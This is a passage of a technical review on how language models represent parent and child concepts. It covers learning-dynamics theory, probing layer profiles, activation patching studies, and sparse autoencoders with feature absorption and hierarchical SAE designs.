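The theory also covers only fixed word vectors. It doesn't account for context, so it can't explain how a model distinguishes the two senses of "bat". Nava and Wyart filtered out ambiguous words. The theory doesn't describe how a model's layers transform hidden states either, though Nava and Wyart did test the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using single words such as "Animal" as prompts. Alignment was above the baselines but much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. Hidden states may contain structure that co-occurrence doesn't explain, or a bare word at one untuned layer may be a poor way to measure them.

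### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a different task from word2vec's. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to a simplified model of next-token prediction, in which concepts again emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. It draws on the theory of learning in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which has become the starting point for much of this work.

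Saxe and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, which learns to predict an item's properties from its name. They broke the data down into patterns that link groups of items to groups of properties. Each pattern has a strength s, its singular value. If learning starts from a small strength ε, the network needs a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn the pattern, where τ sets the unit of time.

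Suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose each have one property shared by all four, one shared only with the other animal or plant, and one of their own. The singular values are 2.65 for what all four have in common, 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 for each finer distinction. With ε = 0.001, the network learns these after about 3.0τ, 4.3τ and 6.9τ. A network without a hidden layer takes τ ln(s/ε), or 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so it learns everything at roughly the same time. The coarse-to-fine order therefore depends on both the data and the network's depth.

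Halfway through training, the network can distinguish animals from plants but not yet canaries from salmon. It therefore starts to predict that salmon can fly, and stops once it learns the finer distinction. So a network can wrongly assign one item's property to a similar item just because it has not finished learning.

The theory also treats category membership as a matter of degree. A sparrow lies further along the direction for birds than a penguin does, because the sparrow shares more properties with other birds. Park and colleagues' theory instead gives every member of a category the same score.

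Yang and colleagues build on this approach to work out how their "abstraction" score α, the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts such as red and blue shapes, develops during training. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, training ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how strongly the difference between shapes in the network's inputs depends on colour, relative to the part of that difference that both colours share. The term ν_y measures the same thing in the outputs the network has to produce.

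With arbitrary labels as inputs, νₓ is 1. If ν_y is 0.25, the target outputs have an α of 0.6, while the trained network has an α of 0.33, or 0.53 with six hidden layers. In this example, depth brings the trained network closer to the abstraction of its targets but never beyond it. During training, α can overshoot its final value, and it stays near 1 for a long time if the initial weights are small. A model could therefore look more abstract partway through training than at the end.

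They also proved that two common kinds of nonlinear step weaken α, and looked for the same effect in Gemma 4 E2B. They replaced the nonlinear function in one block with a straight line and measured α just after it. α rose for all 18 concepts they tested, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

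These results apply to concepts that combine freely, such as shape and colour, where every shape can come in every colour. Concepts in an is-a tree don't combine this way, because the difference between a dog and a cat has no counterpart among vehicles. The formula can describe whether the difference between "animal" and "vehicle" points in the same direction for different pairs of their children, but not how a child concept differs from its parent.

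### Adding an invented taxonomy during training

Sobotka and colleagues used their invented tree of eight entities to test Saxe and colleagues' prediction on language models. Siblings shared six properties, more distant relatives shared four, and the most distant pairs shared two. Sentences about the entities made up roughly 2–4% of the text for 5,000 training steps.

The researchers recovered the tree from OLMo 2 1B using hidden states at layer 8 of 16. They paired the eight entities to minimize the total distance within pairs, then paired the pairs in the same way. The same procedure failed on the model before this training. The procedure always produces a balanced binary tree, which is the correct shape, but eight names can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. The tree for Pythia 160M was almost correct.

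The extra property that spread from one entity to its sibling never appeared with the sibling in an injected training sequence, so direct co-occurrence can't explain the transfer. The two entities are linked because both occur with the same six other properties. This link goes beyond counting pairs of words, but it is still a statistical pattern, and Saxe and colleagues' simple network would show a similar effect.

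With the same data, larger models memorised the facts faster but generally transferred them to siblings less. The comparison covered Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models from 1 to 7 billion. Longer ordinary training beforehand strengthened the transfer. After training on the invented sentences stopped, both the facts and the transfer faded within a few hundred steps.

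A further experiment comes closer to showing that models use the categories. Sobotka and colleagues trained models only on the shared properties, then gave an entity a new property in the prompt. The models extended this property to the entity's sibling more than to distant entities, so the learned grouping affected how they handled information that was not in their training data. When the examples in the prompt implied a different grouping, the models shifted to that one.

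### Teaching a property of the parent

In those experiments, a property transferred from one sibling to another. A stronger test of abstraction is to teach the model a property of the parent and check whether the model applies it to children that never appear with that property in any text. This test still needs careful design, because co-occurrence also predicts some transfer from parent to child.

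If a model learns that animals are "daxable", a made-up word that it sees nowhere else, the simplest change is to point the "daxable" vector along the "animal" vector. Every other word's score for "daxable" is then proportional to its inner product with "animal". In the organism tree, "bird" and "fish" each get 29% of the score for "animal" (0.572/1.967), "plant" gets 8% and "flower" gets 2%.

But "organism" also gets 29%, because it too is one link from "animal". Inheritance works only down the tree. If all animals are daxable, then all birds are, but not necessarily all organisms. Comparing a concept's children with its parent would therefore help to distinguish an is-a rule from mere closeness.

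In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like this, but without that comparison. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories, replaced the words with nonsense, and taught it to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then tested whether the model could combine the facts it had been taught. For example, it might have to infer that gruds are rony from the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The wrong answers were properties of other categories, so the model could not succeed by picking a familiar word.

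The models applied some of the facts about parent categories to their child categories. They did better with the training documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. In the hardest test, the training text gave only the name of each category's parent. Performance remained poor, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped. When the text included other facts about a category, the models could use its similarity to other members of the parent category to make the inference. The poor results without those facts suggest that the models had been relying more on that similarity than on the is-a link.

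The failure may have other causes. The model had few chances to learn names that appeared with only one fact. For their largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, which may have left out the one fact the model needed. They also tested only one model, an older one.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by first having a model write out inferences from the training documents and adding these to the training data. This is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence of inheritance, because the added text may state the link between child and property that the model was supposed to infer.

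Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied inheritance within a prompt and then intervened on the models. They asked questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. Their 4,032 pairs of categories included similar non-members, such as bees for "bird", and dissimilar ones, such as cabinets. Four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly for 79–90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure. But their preference for "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59–0.68 when similarity was measured from people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out.

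For the intervention, they trained a method to find the part of a hidden state that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They copied that part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, this worked best around the last token of the second category's name. The best success rates across the four models were 80–85%, but they fell to 63–67% on the hard cases, which were members unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. When similarity was measured from text, the fall was smaller, from 86–90% to 81–85%.

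Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle category membership with similarity. The drop in intervention scores on the hard cases is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they scored the interventions against the correct answers, and the models were already less confident in those answers on the hard cases. An intervention that perfectly reproduced a model's own behaviour would therefore also score lower there. The judgement they located is also about a pair of categories, and a model could make it without any component for "bird" that robins and sparrows share.

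A more decisive experiment would combine these designs. A researcher could invent a parent concept and its children, state the is-a links, give the children nothing else in common, and teach the model a property of the parent alone. The children should then acquire the property much more strongly than the parent's own parent does, and more strongly than a word2vec model trained on the same text predicts. The researcher could then use some of the children to find the part of the hidden states that represents the parent, and remove that part from the hidden states of the other children. If those other children lost the inherited property but kept the facts specific to them, the model would be using one representation of the parent for all its children.

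## Finding the layers where parent and child appear

A researcher has to know which layers hold the parent part of a hidden state before removing it. The order in which the parent and child concepts appear is also evidence about whether models build up abstractions. The child should become available at earlier layers than the parent if a model builds up from "dog" to "animal", and at later layers if it starts with a broad category and narrows it down.

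### Drawing a layer profile

A layer profile shows how well a probe works at each layer. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, using the same words and split, and plots the accuracy on held-out examples. The table below gives invented figures for a model with six layers. The probe for "animal" is tested on child concepts left out of its training data, and the probe for "dog" is tested on telling dogs from other animals in new sentences. The control rows give the accuracy on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

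| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal", accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "Animal", control | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Dog", accuracy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| "Dog", control | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The control for "dog" is high in the early layers because a probe can easily recognise a familiar word there and recall its label. Researchers can use several methods to reduce accuracy or selectivity (accuracy minus control) to a single layer number, and in this example these give different answers about which concept comes first.

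| Summary | "Animal" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| First layer with accuracy of at least 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Centre of gravity of accuracy | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| Layer with the highest selectivity | 5 | 6 |
| First layer with selectivity of at least 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Centre of gravity of selectivity above its lowest value | 4.45 | 4.81 |

By accuracy, "dog" comes first on all three measures. By selectivity, "animal" does.

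The centre of gravity is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its score. If the scores are raw accuracies, a completely flat profile has its centre exactly halfway through the network. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* used raw accuracies for probes that recognise hypernym and hyponym pairs, and every centre fell near the middle. Accuracy at the best layer was less than 0.1 above the average over all layers, so the formula would have put the centres there almost regardless of what the models do. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, avoid this problem by first subtracting the worst layer's selectivity from every layer's score.

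A centre of gravity can also fall in layers that contain little of the information being measured. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) found that one kind of local information in Llama 3.3 70B peaked at layers 12–16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25–33. A single centre for those two peaks would probably lie in the dip.

With a threshold alone, one noisy layer can decide the result. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a more careful rule to determine when 35 WordNet categories appear in unembedding vectors during training. A category counts as decodable only once its accuracy stays at or above 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. The same rule would work for layers, with the input embedding as the starting point.

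Selectivity depends on how hard the control is. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the controls for some tasks scored below zero on unseen items, so selectivity was higher than the probe's own score. For two grammatical tasks, the control beat the real probe throughout training, which made selectivity negative. Selectivity can also be low because there are few labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for object colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–99% of the time, but the control did equally well because there are so few colours. The same problem can arise at the top of a concept hierarchy, which also has few labels.

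### Why a later peak need not mean later computation

A probe finds where information is easy to read, which may not be where the model computes it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the input token from hidden states. The probes performed best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, and performance partly recovered in later layers. The token's identity was already in the input, so the recovery can't mark where the model first computes it. More likely, the model stores the same information in different forms at different depths. A late peak for "animal" could arise the same way.

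Early peaks can also be misleading. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for some components of an emotion peaked in very early layers but worked poorly when applied to later ones. The paper treats the early signal as superficial, but the probes would also work poorly if later layers represented the same information in a different form.

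The peak layer also depends on how researchers present the words. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. When the models read each word alone, the profiles varied more and peaked later. Averaging each word's states over 50 sentences gave flatter profiles that stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model.

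Some profiles may have no meaningful peak. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the average detection score for 175 concepts was nearly constant from the first layer to the last in all four models. Fine-grained concepts such as "bird" were among the hardest to detect, but that is a difference in detection strength, not in layer.

### Activation patching in six models

Interventions can give better evidence of what the model uses. In *activation patching*, a researcher saves a hidden state while the model reads one text, inserts it while the model reads another, and measures how the output changes. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) used this method in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* to compare the locations of parent and child concepts.

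They sampled 1,300 nouns for animals, food and trees from WordNet and had Grok-3, xAI's language model, arrange them into hierarchies. Grok-3 used only some of the nouns, which left 892 source prompts covering 241 concepts. One person checked the dataset and corrected fewer than 4% of the answers.

1. The model reads a source prompt that ends in a noun, such as "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The researchers save the noun's hidden state at every layer.
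2. The model reads a target prompt about a different noun, such as "The color of a cherry is". The researchers record the score, or logit, that it gives to "yellow".
3. They run the target prompt again with the state for "turmeric" in place of the state for "cherry" at one layer, and record how much the logit for "yellow" rises. They repeat this for each layer.
4. They take the five layers with the largest rises Δ and calculate the noun's centre of gravity, Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the layer number and wᵢ = exp(Δᵢ)/Σ exp(Δⱼ).
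5. They average the centres of all the nouns filed under a concept, and check whether each child concept has a lower average than its parent.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the child came first.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 71 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 76 | 76 |
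| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 63 | 69 |

Almeida and colleagues summarise this as children coming first "around 61-78% of the time", a range that covers 12 of the 18 results. A Wilcoxon test, which accounts for the size of each difference, was significant at the 0.05 level in 16 of the 18 cases. A binomial test, which counts only how often each concept came first, was significant in 14.

They also patched single attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Children came significantly earlier in only six of the 18 cases. In seven, the p-value was above 0.95, which on a one-sided test points towards parents coming first. Almeida and colleagues conclude that each concept is spread over many heads. They acknowledge that patching one head at a time may have too small an effect to locate such a concept. If so, the order of the heads is weak evidence about whether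 parents or children come first.

### Does the measure locate "animal"?

The target prompts are about properties such as colour, never about the noun's category. A model can answer that turmeric is yellow without representing "spice". Some source prompts also contain the answer, such as "yellow" for turmeric, so the patch may just copy that word from one prompt to the other.

The score for a parent concept also comes from the nouns listed under it, so the score for "animal" need not involve the word "animal". Almeida and colleagues told Grok-3 to list only items one level below each concept. The nouns for "food" would then be fairly general, like "dish", and the nouns for "dish" would be specific, like "omelette". The two sets of nouns being compared therefore differ in generality, but also in familiarity, length and how definite a colour the things they name have.

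Definiteness matters because the centre of gravity depends on how strong an effect is as well as where it occurs. If patching "omelette" at layers 2 to 6 raises the answer's logit by 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1, the exponential weights put 69% of the total on layer 2, and the centre is 2.4. If "dish" has the same profile at a tenth of the strength, because dishes have no typical colour, the weights are almost equal and the centre moves to 3.7. "Dish" would then count as stored later even though its effect peaks at the same layer. If general nouns usually have weaker effects, and the effects are largest in early layers, this alone would put children before parents.

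Patching a noun probably has its largest effects in fairly early layers. Patching it at the input is nearly the same as replacing the word in the question. By the later layers, the information used from the noun has already been copied to the tokens after it, which is probably also why Sakata and colleagues' edits to later layers had so little effect. *Context Is King* (2026) likewise found that patches at an entity's own token took effect in early to middle layers. A noun's centre of gravity therefore depends both on the layer where its meaning is complete and on how many layers continue to copy information from it to later tokens.

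When a name has several tokens, Almeida and colleagues average the tokens' states and insert the average at each token of the target noun. At the first layer, an average of word fragments may mean very little, so long names could appear to be stored in later layers than they are.

To check whether familiarity explained the order, Almeida and colleagues looked up word frequencies in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. They left out trees because most of the tree names weren't in it. Of the remaining 12 combinations of model and category, six showed a significant link between a child's frequency and whether it came before its parent. In four of those six, the children that came after their parents were more frequent than those that came before. If rare words simply took longer to process, the later children would be the less frequent ones, so familiarity does not explain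 the result in any simple way. But frequency was related to the order in half the cases, and the check could not cover the rarest words.

The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the pairs as independent. The dataset has 45 pairs of parent and child trees but only six parents, and all the children of a parent are compared with the same score. If one parent's score is too high by chance, that can push seven or eight pairs in the same direction. Food has only eight parents, and animals have 16.

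The study shows that, by this measure, swapping in a more specific noun tends to have its main effect at slightly earlier layers in most models. A cleaner test would use the same noun for both levels. A researcher could patch "robin" into two questions, one whose answer depends on its being a bird, such as what covers its body, and one whose answer depends on its being a robin, such as the colour of its breast. The noun's familiarity and spelling would then be the same for both questions, and dividing each curve by its maximum would remove differences in strength.

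### Complex, abstract and general

Almeida and colleagues present their result as consistent with earlier work in which complex concepts appear at deeper layers. In that work, a task is *complex* if it takes many steps or is hard for the model. This is different from a concept being *general*, which means it covers many kinds of thing, or *abstract*, which means it is intangible.

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied how a concept's complexity relates to the layer where it appears. They trained linear probes at every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models on nine yes-or-no tasks. The probes could tell at early layers whether a statement placed a city in the right country, but on questions that need several steps of reasoning, they did not reliably exceed 70% accuracy at any layer. Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire complex concepts at deeper layers.

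The conclusion is partly built into the definitions, because Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes succeed on it at early or middle layers. They also measure difficulty by how often three models answered correctly when asked directly, and the two measures do not always agree. The models got 65% right on common-knowledge claims, the second-lowest score, yet Jin and colleagues class that dataset as easy because probe performance levels off early. They class as complex a set of factual statements on which the models scored higher, at 71%. An early plateau can also mean that the probe never improves.

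Jin and colleagues define a profile's "jumping point" as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. This rule is biased against jumps from high accuracy, since a profile at 0.9 has to reach 0.99 at the next layer, while one at 0.5 only has to reach 0.55.

Simple properties can also peak in late layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that in all six models, the first letter of a word was most readable in the last 10–13% of the layers, probably because the model was about to write it.

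*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2026) studied abstractness using people's ratings of how concrete words are. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Probes could separate the most abstract words from the most concrete ones in early layers, but finer distinctions were harder, especially among abstract words. Tikhomirova and Wulff found broadly similar results, with concreteness peaking later than word frequency.

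Neither study compares parents with children, but the effect of fine distinctions matters for any study that does. Telling animals from vehicles is easier than telling dogs from wolves, so a probe for the parent may cross a fixed threshold at an earlier layer just because its negatives are easier. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its probes reached about 60% accuracy on broad semantic labels and 15% on exact words. However, the exact words were spread over some 3,400 classes, and a third of the test examples had words missing from the probe's training data, so the paper is cautious about concluding which is easier to read.

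### Evidence that parents come first

Several studies suggest the opposite order to Almeida and colleagues' main result. Tian, He and colleagues (2025), in *MindCraft*, report that models separate broad distinctions before fine ones. They change one word in a prompt and compare the two versions at the last token. At each layer, they keep the ten strongest components of the value vector, which is what an attention layer passes on from a token. The concepts "branch" at the first layer where the cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors falls below 0.9, and the branching layers of several words form a *concept tree*.

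These trees seem to branch earlier for words that matter more to the rest of the prompt, and they don't describe is-a hierarchies. In a prompt about a patient, changing "diabetes" to "hypertension" made the tree branch earlier than changing "March" to "July" did, though neither pair is more general than the other. Adding an instruction that the year was extremely important made "2024" and "2025" branch earlier. The evidence comes mainly from six example prompts in one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

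Other hints come from how a model chooses its next word. In one visualised example, *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) converted hidden states at each layer into next-word predictions. It describes layers 5–15 as setting the general context and layers 20–30 as settling on a specific word. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted learned features in Gemma 3 4B that responded to nouns. The total rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24, while the number of features tied to a whole category stayed nearly level. The paper hypothesises that the category features handle the theme of a passage and the others handle the choice of word, but a count of features does not show that the model uses one group to produce the other.

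Almeida and colleagues' method also produced a parent-first result. In Llama 2 7B, only 10 of the 45 tree concepts came before their parents, which would be unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. But the measure was least stable in this case. Using the top three, seven or ten layers instead of five gave centres that correlated with the originals at only 0.64–0.72, compared with at least 0.87 in all other cases. The result is therefore weak evidence for a reversed order in that model.

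The general-to-specific order is clearer in research on training, in line with Saxe and colleagues' theory. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that when GPT-2 small learns a grammatical construction, it treats words as members of a class before it learns how individual words behave. But a distinction that a model learns early in training can still appear at a late layer.

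Both orders may be right, but at different tokens. When a model reads "dog", the specific word is already in the input, so anything the model works out about animals has to come later. When it is about to write "dog", it may represent "animal" before it represents which animal. There is too little evidence from the output side to establish this. A researcher could test it by tracing "dog" and "animal" in the same model, both at the word itself and at the token before it, using probes with equally hard negative examples.

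## Looking for separate parent and child features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for concepts that a researcher has already chosen and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a long list of vectors and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training favours sums with few vectors, which makes an SAE readable but also tends to leave parent concepts off the list. Even if a model stores "animal" as a separate part of "dog", "cat" and "horse", the SAE may list only the three children.

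### What an SAE minimises

For a hidden state h, an SAE computes a list of activations f and then an approximation ĥ of the original state:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one *latent*, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's output vector. Many papers call latents features, but it helps to keep the words apart: a feature is something the model represents, and a latent is the SAE's attempt to capture it. Training minimises

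‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations for each hidden state.

On the shared-part account, dog = p + e1, cat = p + e2 and horse = p + e3. An SAE with one latent each for p, e1, e2 and e3 would represent the parent and the children's own parts separately, but "dog" would activate two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE could instead have three latents, with vectors along p + e1, p + e2 and p + e3, each scaled to length 1. "Dog" would then activate one latent at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both SAEs reproduce every animal exactly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which has no latent for "animal" even though every animal contains p.

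On the average account, where the animals share nothing, the SAE would also learn one latent for each animal, so the words that activate each latent would not distinguish the two accounts. The cosine between any two animal latents' output vectors would be 0.5 on the shared-part account and 0 on the average account. But it would also be 0.5 if the animals overlapped only in pairs.

### Feature splitting and absorption

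Wider SAEs often replace one general latent with several specific ones, for example "math" with "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It is fairly easy to notice because the specific latents together still cover the general concept.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that is harder to see, called *feature absorption*. An SAE latent seems to represent the parent but does not activate on some of the children, because those children's own latents have absorbed the parent's direction.

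They first produced it in a toy model. They built vectors of 50 numbers from four features, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and trained an SAE with four latents on the sums. One feature was present with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed one of the rarer features to occur only together with the common one, as "dog" occurs only with "animal", while keeping its overall rate at 0.05. The SAE now treated the pair differently:

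| What the vector contains | Probability | Active latents if the SAE separates the two | Active latents in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.20 | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | parent and child | child |
| Neither | 0.75 | none | none |

The child latent's output vector was the sum of both features, so the reconstruction still included both. The average number of active latents for this pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The two independent features each still had their own latent.

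A short proof shows why training goes this way. Let a be the parent's direction, c the child's, and δ the degree of absorption. Give the parent latent the encoder weights a − δc and the child latent the output vector c + δa. When both features are present, the parent latent activates at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)a + (c + δa) = a + c.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the penalty, (2 − δ)λ, falls from 2λ at δ = 0 to λ at δ = 1, where the parent latent is inactive. The saving in the proof is too large because the child latent's output vector gets longer as δ grows. With output vectors fixed at length 1, the penalty still falls as δ rises, but only from 2λ to 1.41λ.

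The parent latent can weaken when the child is present even if the hierarchy isn't strict. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 for the two together. When the parent's strength varied from case to case, the parent latent dropped to 0.22 with the child present, and to zero if the parent was also a little weaker than usual.

### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

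Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words. The letter corresponds to the parent and the word to the child, because "short" always starts with S, but so do many other words. This one-way co-occurrence is the same as in an is-a relation, although a word is not a kind of letter.

One SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but another latent, which fired on variants of that word, did. The second latent's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

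The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. This reduced the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant if they removed the probe's direction from the latent's output vector before zeroing it. The model was therefore using the parent's direction, which the SAE had included in the child latent's output vector.

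Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. No SAE latent matched the linear probes at detecting first letters. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, because a case counted only if the main latents did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominated.

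If animals behave the same way, an SAE with many latents would have separate ones for dogs, cats and other common animals. Its "animal" latent might then fire mainly on species too rare to have their own latents. A researcher who saw that it didn't fire on "dog" could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals.

Adding latents has a geometric limit too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when one ReLU latent can fire on all examples of a concept and nothing else. The smallest convex region around the examples must not touch the smallest closed convex region around everything else. If "dog" lay between "wolf" and "fox", no single latent could fire for dogs alone, but two latents could identify dogs by firing together. They conclude that splitting is not a general solution for hierarchies,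 where a child must be separated from the rest of its parent.

### When the parent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean almost the opposite. The children collapse into the parent, so the SAE keeps a latent for "fruit" and loses those for "apple", "banana" and "pear". The paper also works out when this collapse gives a lower training loss.

Let v be the parent's direction and r₁, r₂ and so on the children's own directions, all orthonormal. Each child is v + αrᵢ, where α measures how distinctive the children are. When k children are present at once, the hidden state is

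h = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

Here λ is a fixed price for each active latent, however strongly it activates. With one latent per child, the SAE reproduces h exactly and pays kλ. With a parent latent alone, it pays λ but misses the children's own parts, which adds an error of kα². The parent alone is cheaper when λ + kα² < kλ, or

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the boundary works out as follows.

| Children present | Cost with child latents | Cost with the parent alone | Parent alone is cheaper when |
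|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ + 0.25 | never |
| 2 | 2λ | λ + 0.5 | λ > 0.5 |
| 5 | 5λ | λ + 1.25 | λ > 0.3125 |

The boundary falls as k rises because one parent latent then replaces more child latents. The first row is the relevant one for most work on concept hierarchies, since the hidden state for "dog" normally contains only one animal, and the parent latent alone is never the best solution there. The theory fits states that contain several siblings at once, perhaps at the end of a list of fruits.

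The same loss terms also disfavor the arrangement that would be correct under the shared-part account. An SAE with one latent for v and one for each r needs k + 1 latents to reproduce h, one more than an SAE with a latent for each whole child. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues show that using the parent with only some of the children's own parts never gives a lower loss than both of the simpler options. A separate list of parent and child parts does not have the lowest loss at any value of λ.

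### Correlations in Pythia-160m

On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within about 5% of the observed one in all 30 settings tested. This test checked the loss formulas without training any SAEs. SAEs trained on similar data came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the parts specific to each child.

For a real model, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues took public Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of words from WordNet. They measured how much better the SAE's output vectors matched a family's parent direction than its children's directions. A family with a low boundary should favour the parent, so the predicted correlation between the boundary and this gap is negative. These are rank correlations with family size held constant:

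| Word families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families | −0.605 | −0.914 |

Groups of randomly chosen siblings did not reproduce the correlations for new families, so the arithmetic alone does not explain those correlations. But the researchers adopted this measure only after their preregistered test failed. That test used the latent that fired most strongly for each word, and it required a correlation of −0.6 or below but gave +0.41. They traced the failure to family size and developed the new measure on the first set of families, choosing a different way of estimating the parent direction for each layer. They fixed those choices before scoring the new families, so the second row is much better evidence than the first.

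It is less clear how far the correlations support the theory. The boundary depends on k and α, and on real text the researchers used family size in place of k. With family size held constant, only α varies. The result is then that SAEs favour the parent direction in families whose members are more alike, which one might expect without any theory of a boundary.

An intervention at layer 6 gave no evidence of a separate parent feature. Adding the parent direction to the hidden state raised the score of the parent's name, relative to other categories, by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child's direction raised that score by the same amount, while a random direction had almost no effect. Both directions affect the output, but the experiment cannot show which part of them belongs to the parent.

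### SAEs built for hierarchies

Several newer designs are meant to help SAEs learn parent features. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the latents in nested groups. Each group has to reconstruct the hidden state by itself, which encourages the latents in the smallest group to be general.

The hierarchical SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* gives every top-level latent a small SAE with 16 or 64 child latents. At most one child latent can fire under each parent, and only while the parent is active. The child latents' vectors lie in a space of four or eight dimensions. The design is based on Park and colleagues' theory of parent and child vectors.

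*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, but it allows up to four levels. Each level, together with those above it, has to reconstruct the hidden state. During training, the method moves child latents that never fire to parents that need more of them.

*Matching-pursuit SAEs* (Costa et al., 2025) change how the SAE chooses latents. They pick the latent that best matches the hidden state, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what remains. After the SAE subtracts the contribution of an "animal" latent from the hidden state for "dog", its next choice should depend mainly on what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

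The table compares the four designs with Top-K SAEs. The hierarchical SAE results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and the others come from Cao, Nhat and colleagues' comparison on layer 5 of GPT-2 small.

| Design | Absorption | Reconstruction | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical SAE | Lower, and grows more slowly with width | Much better | More similar latents for the same sentence in different languages |
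| Tree SAE | Lower | Better | Most parent-child pairs by its creators' test |
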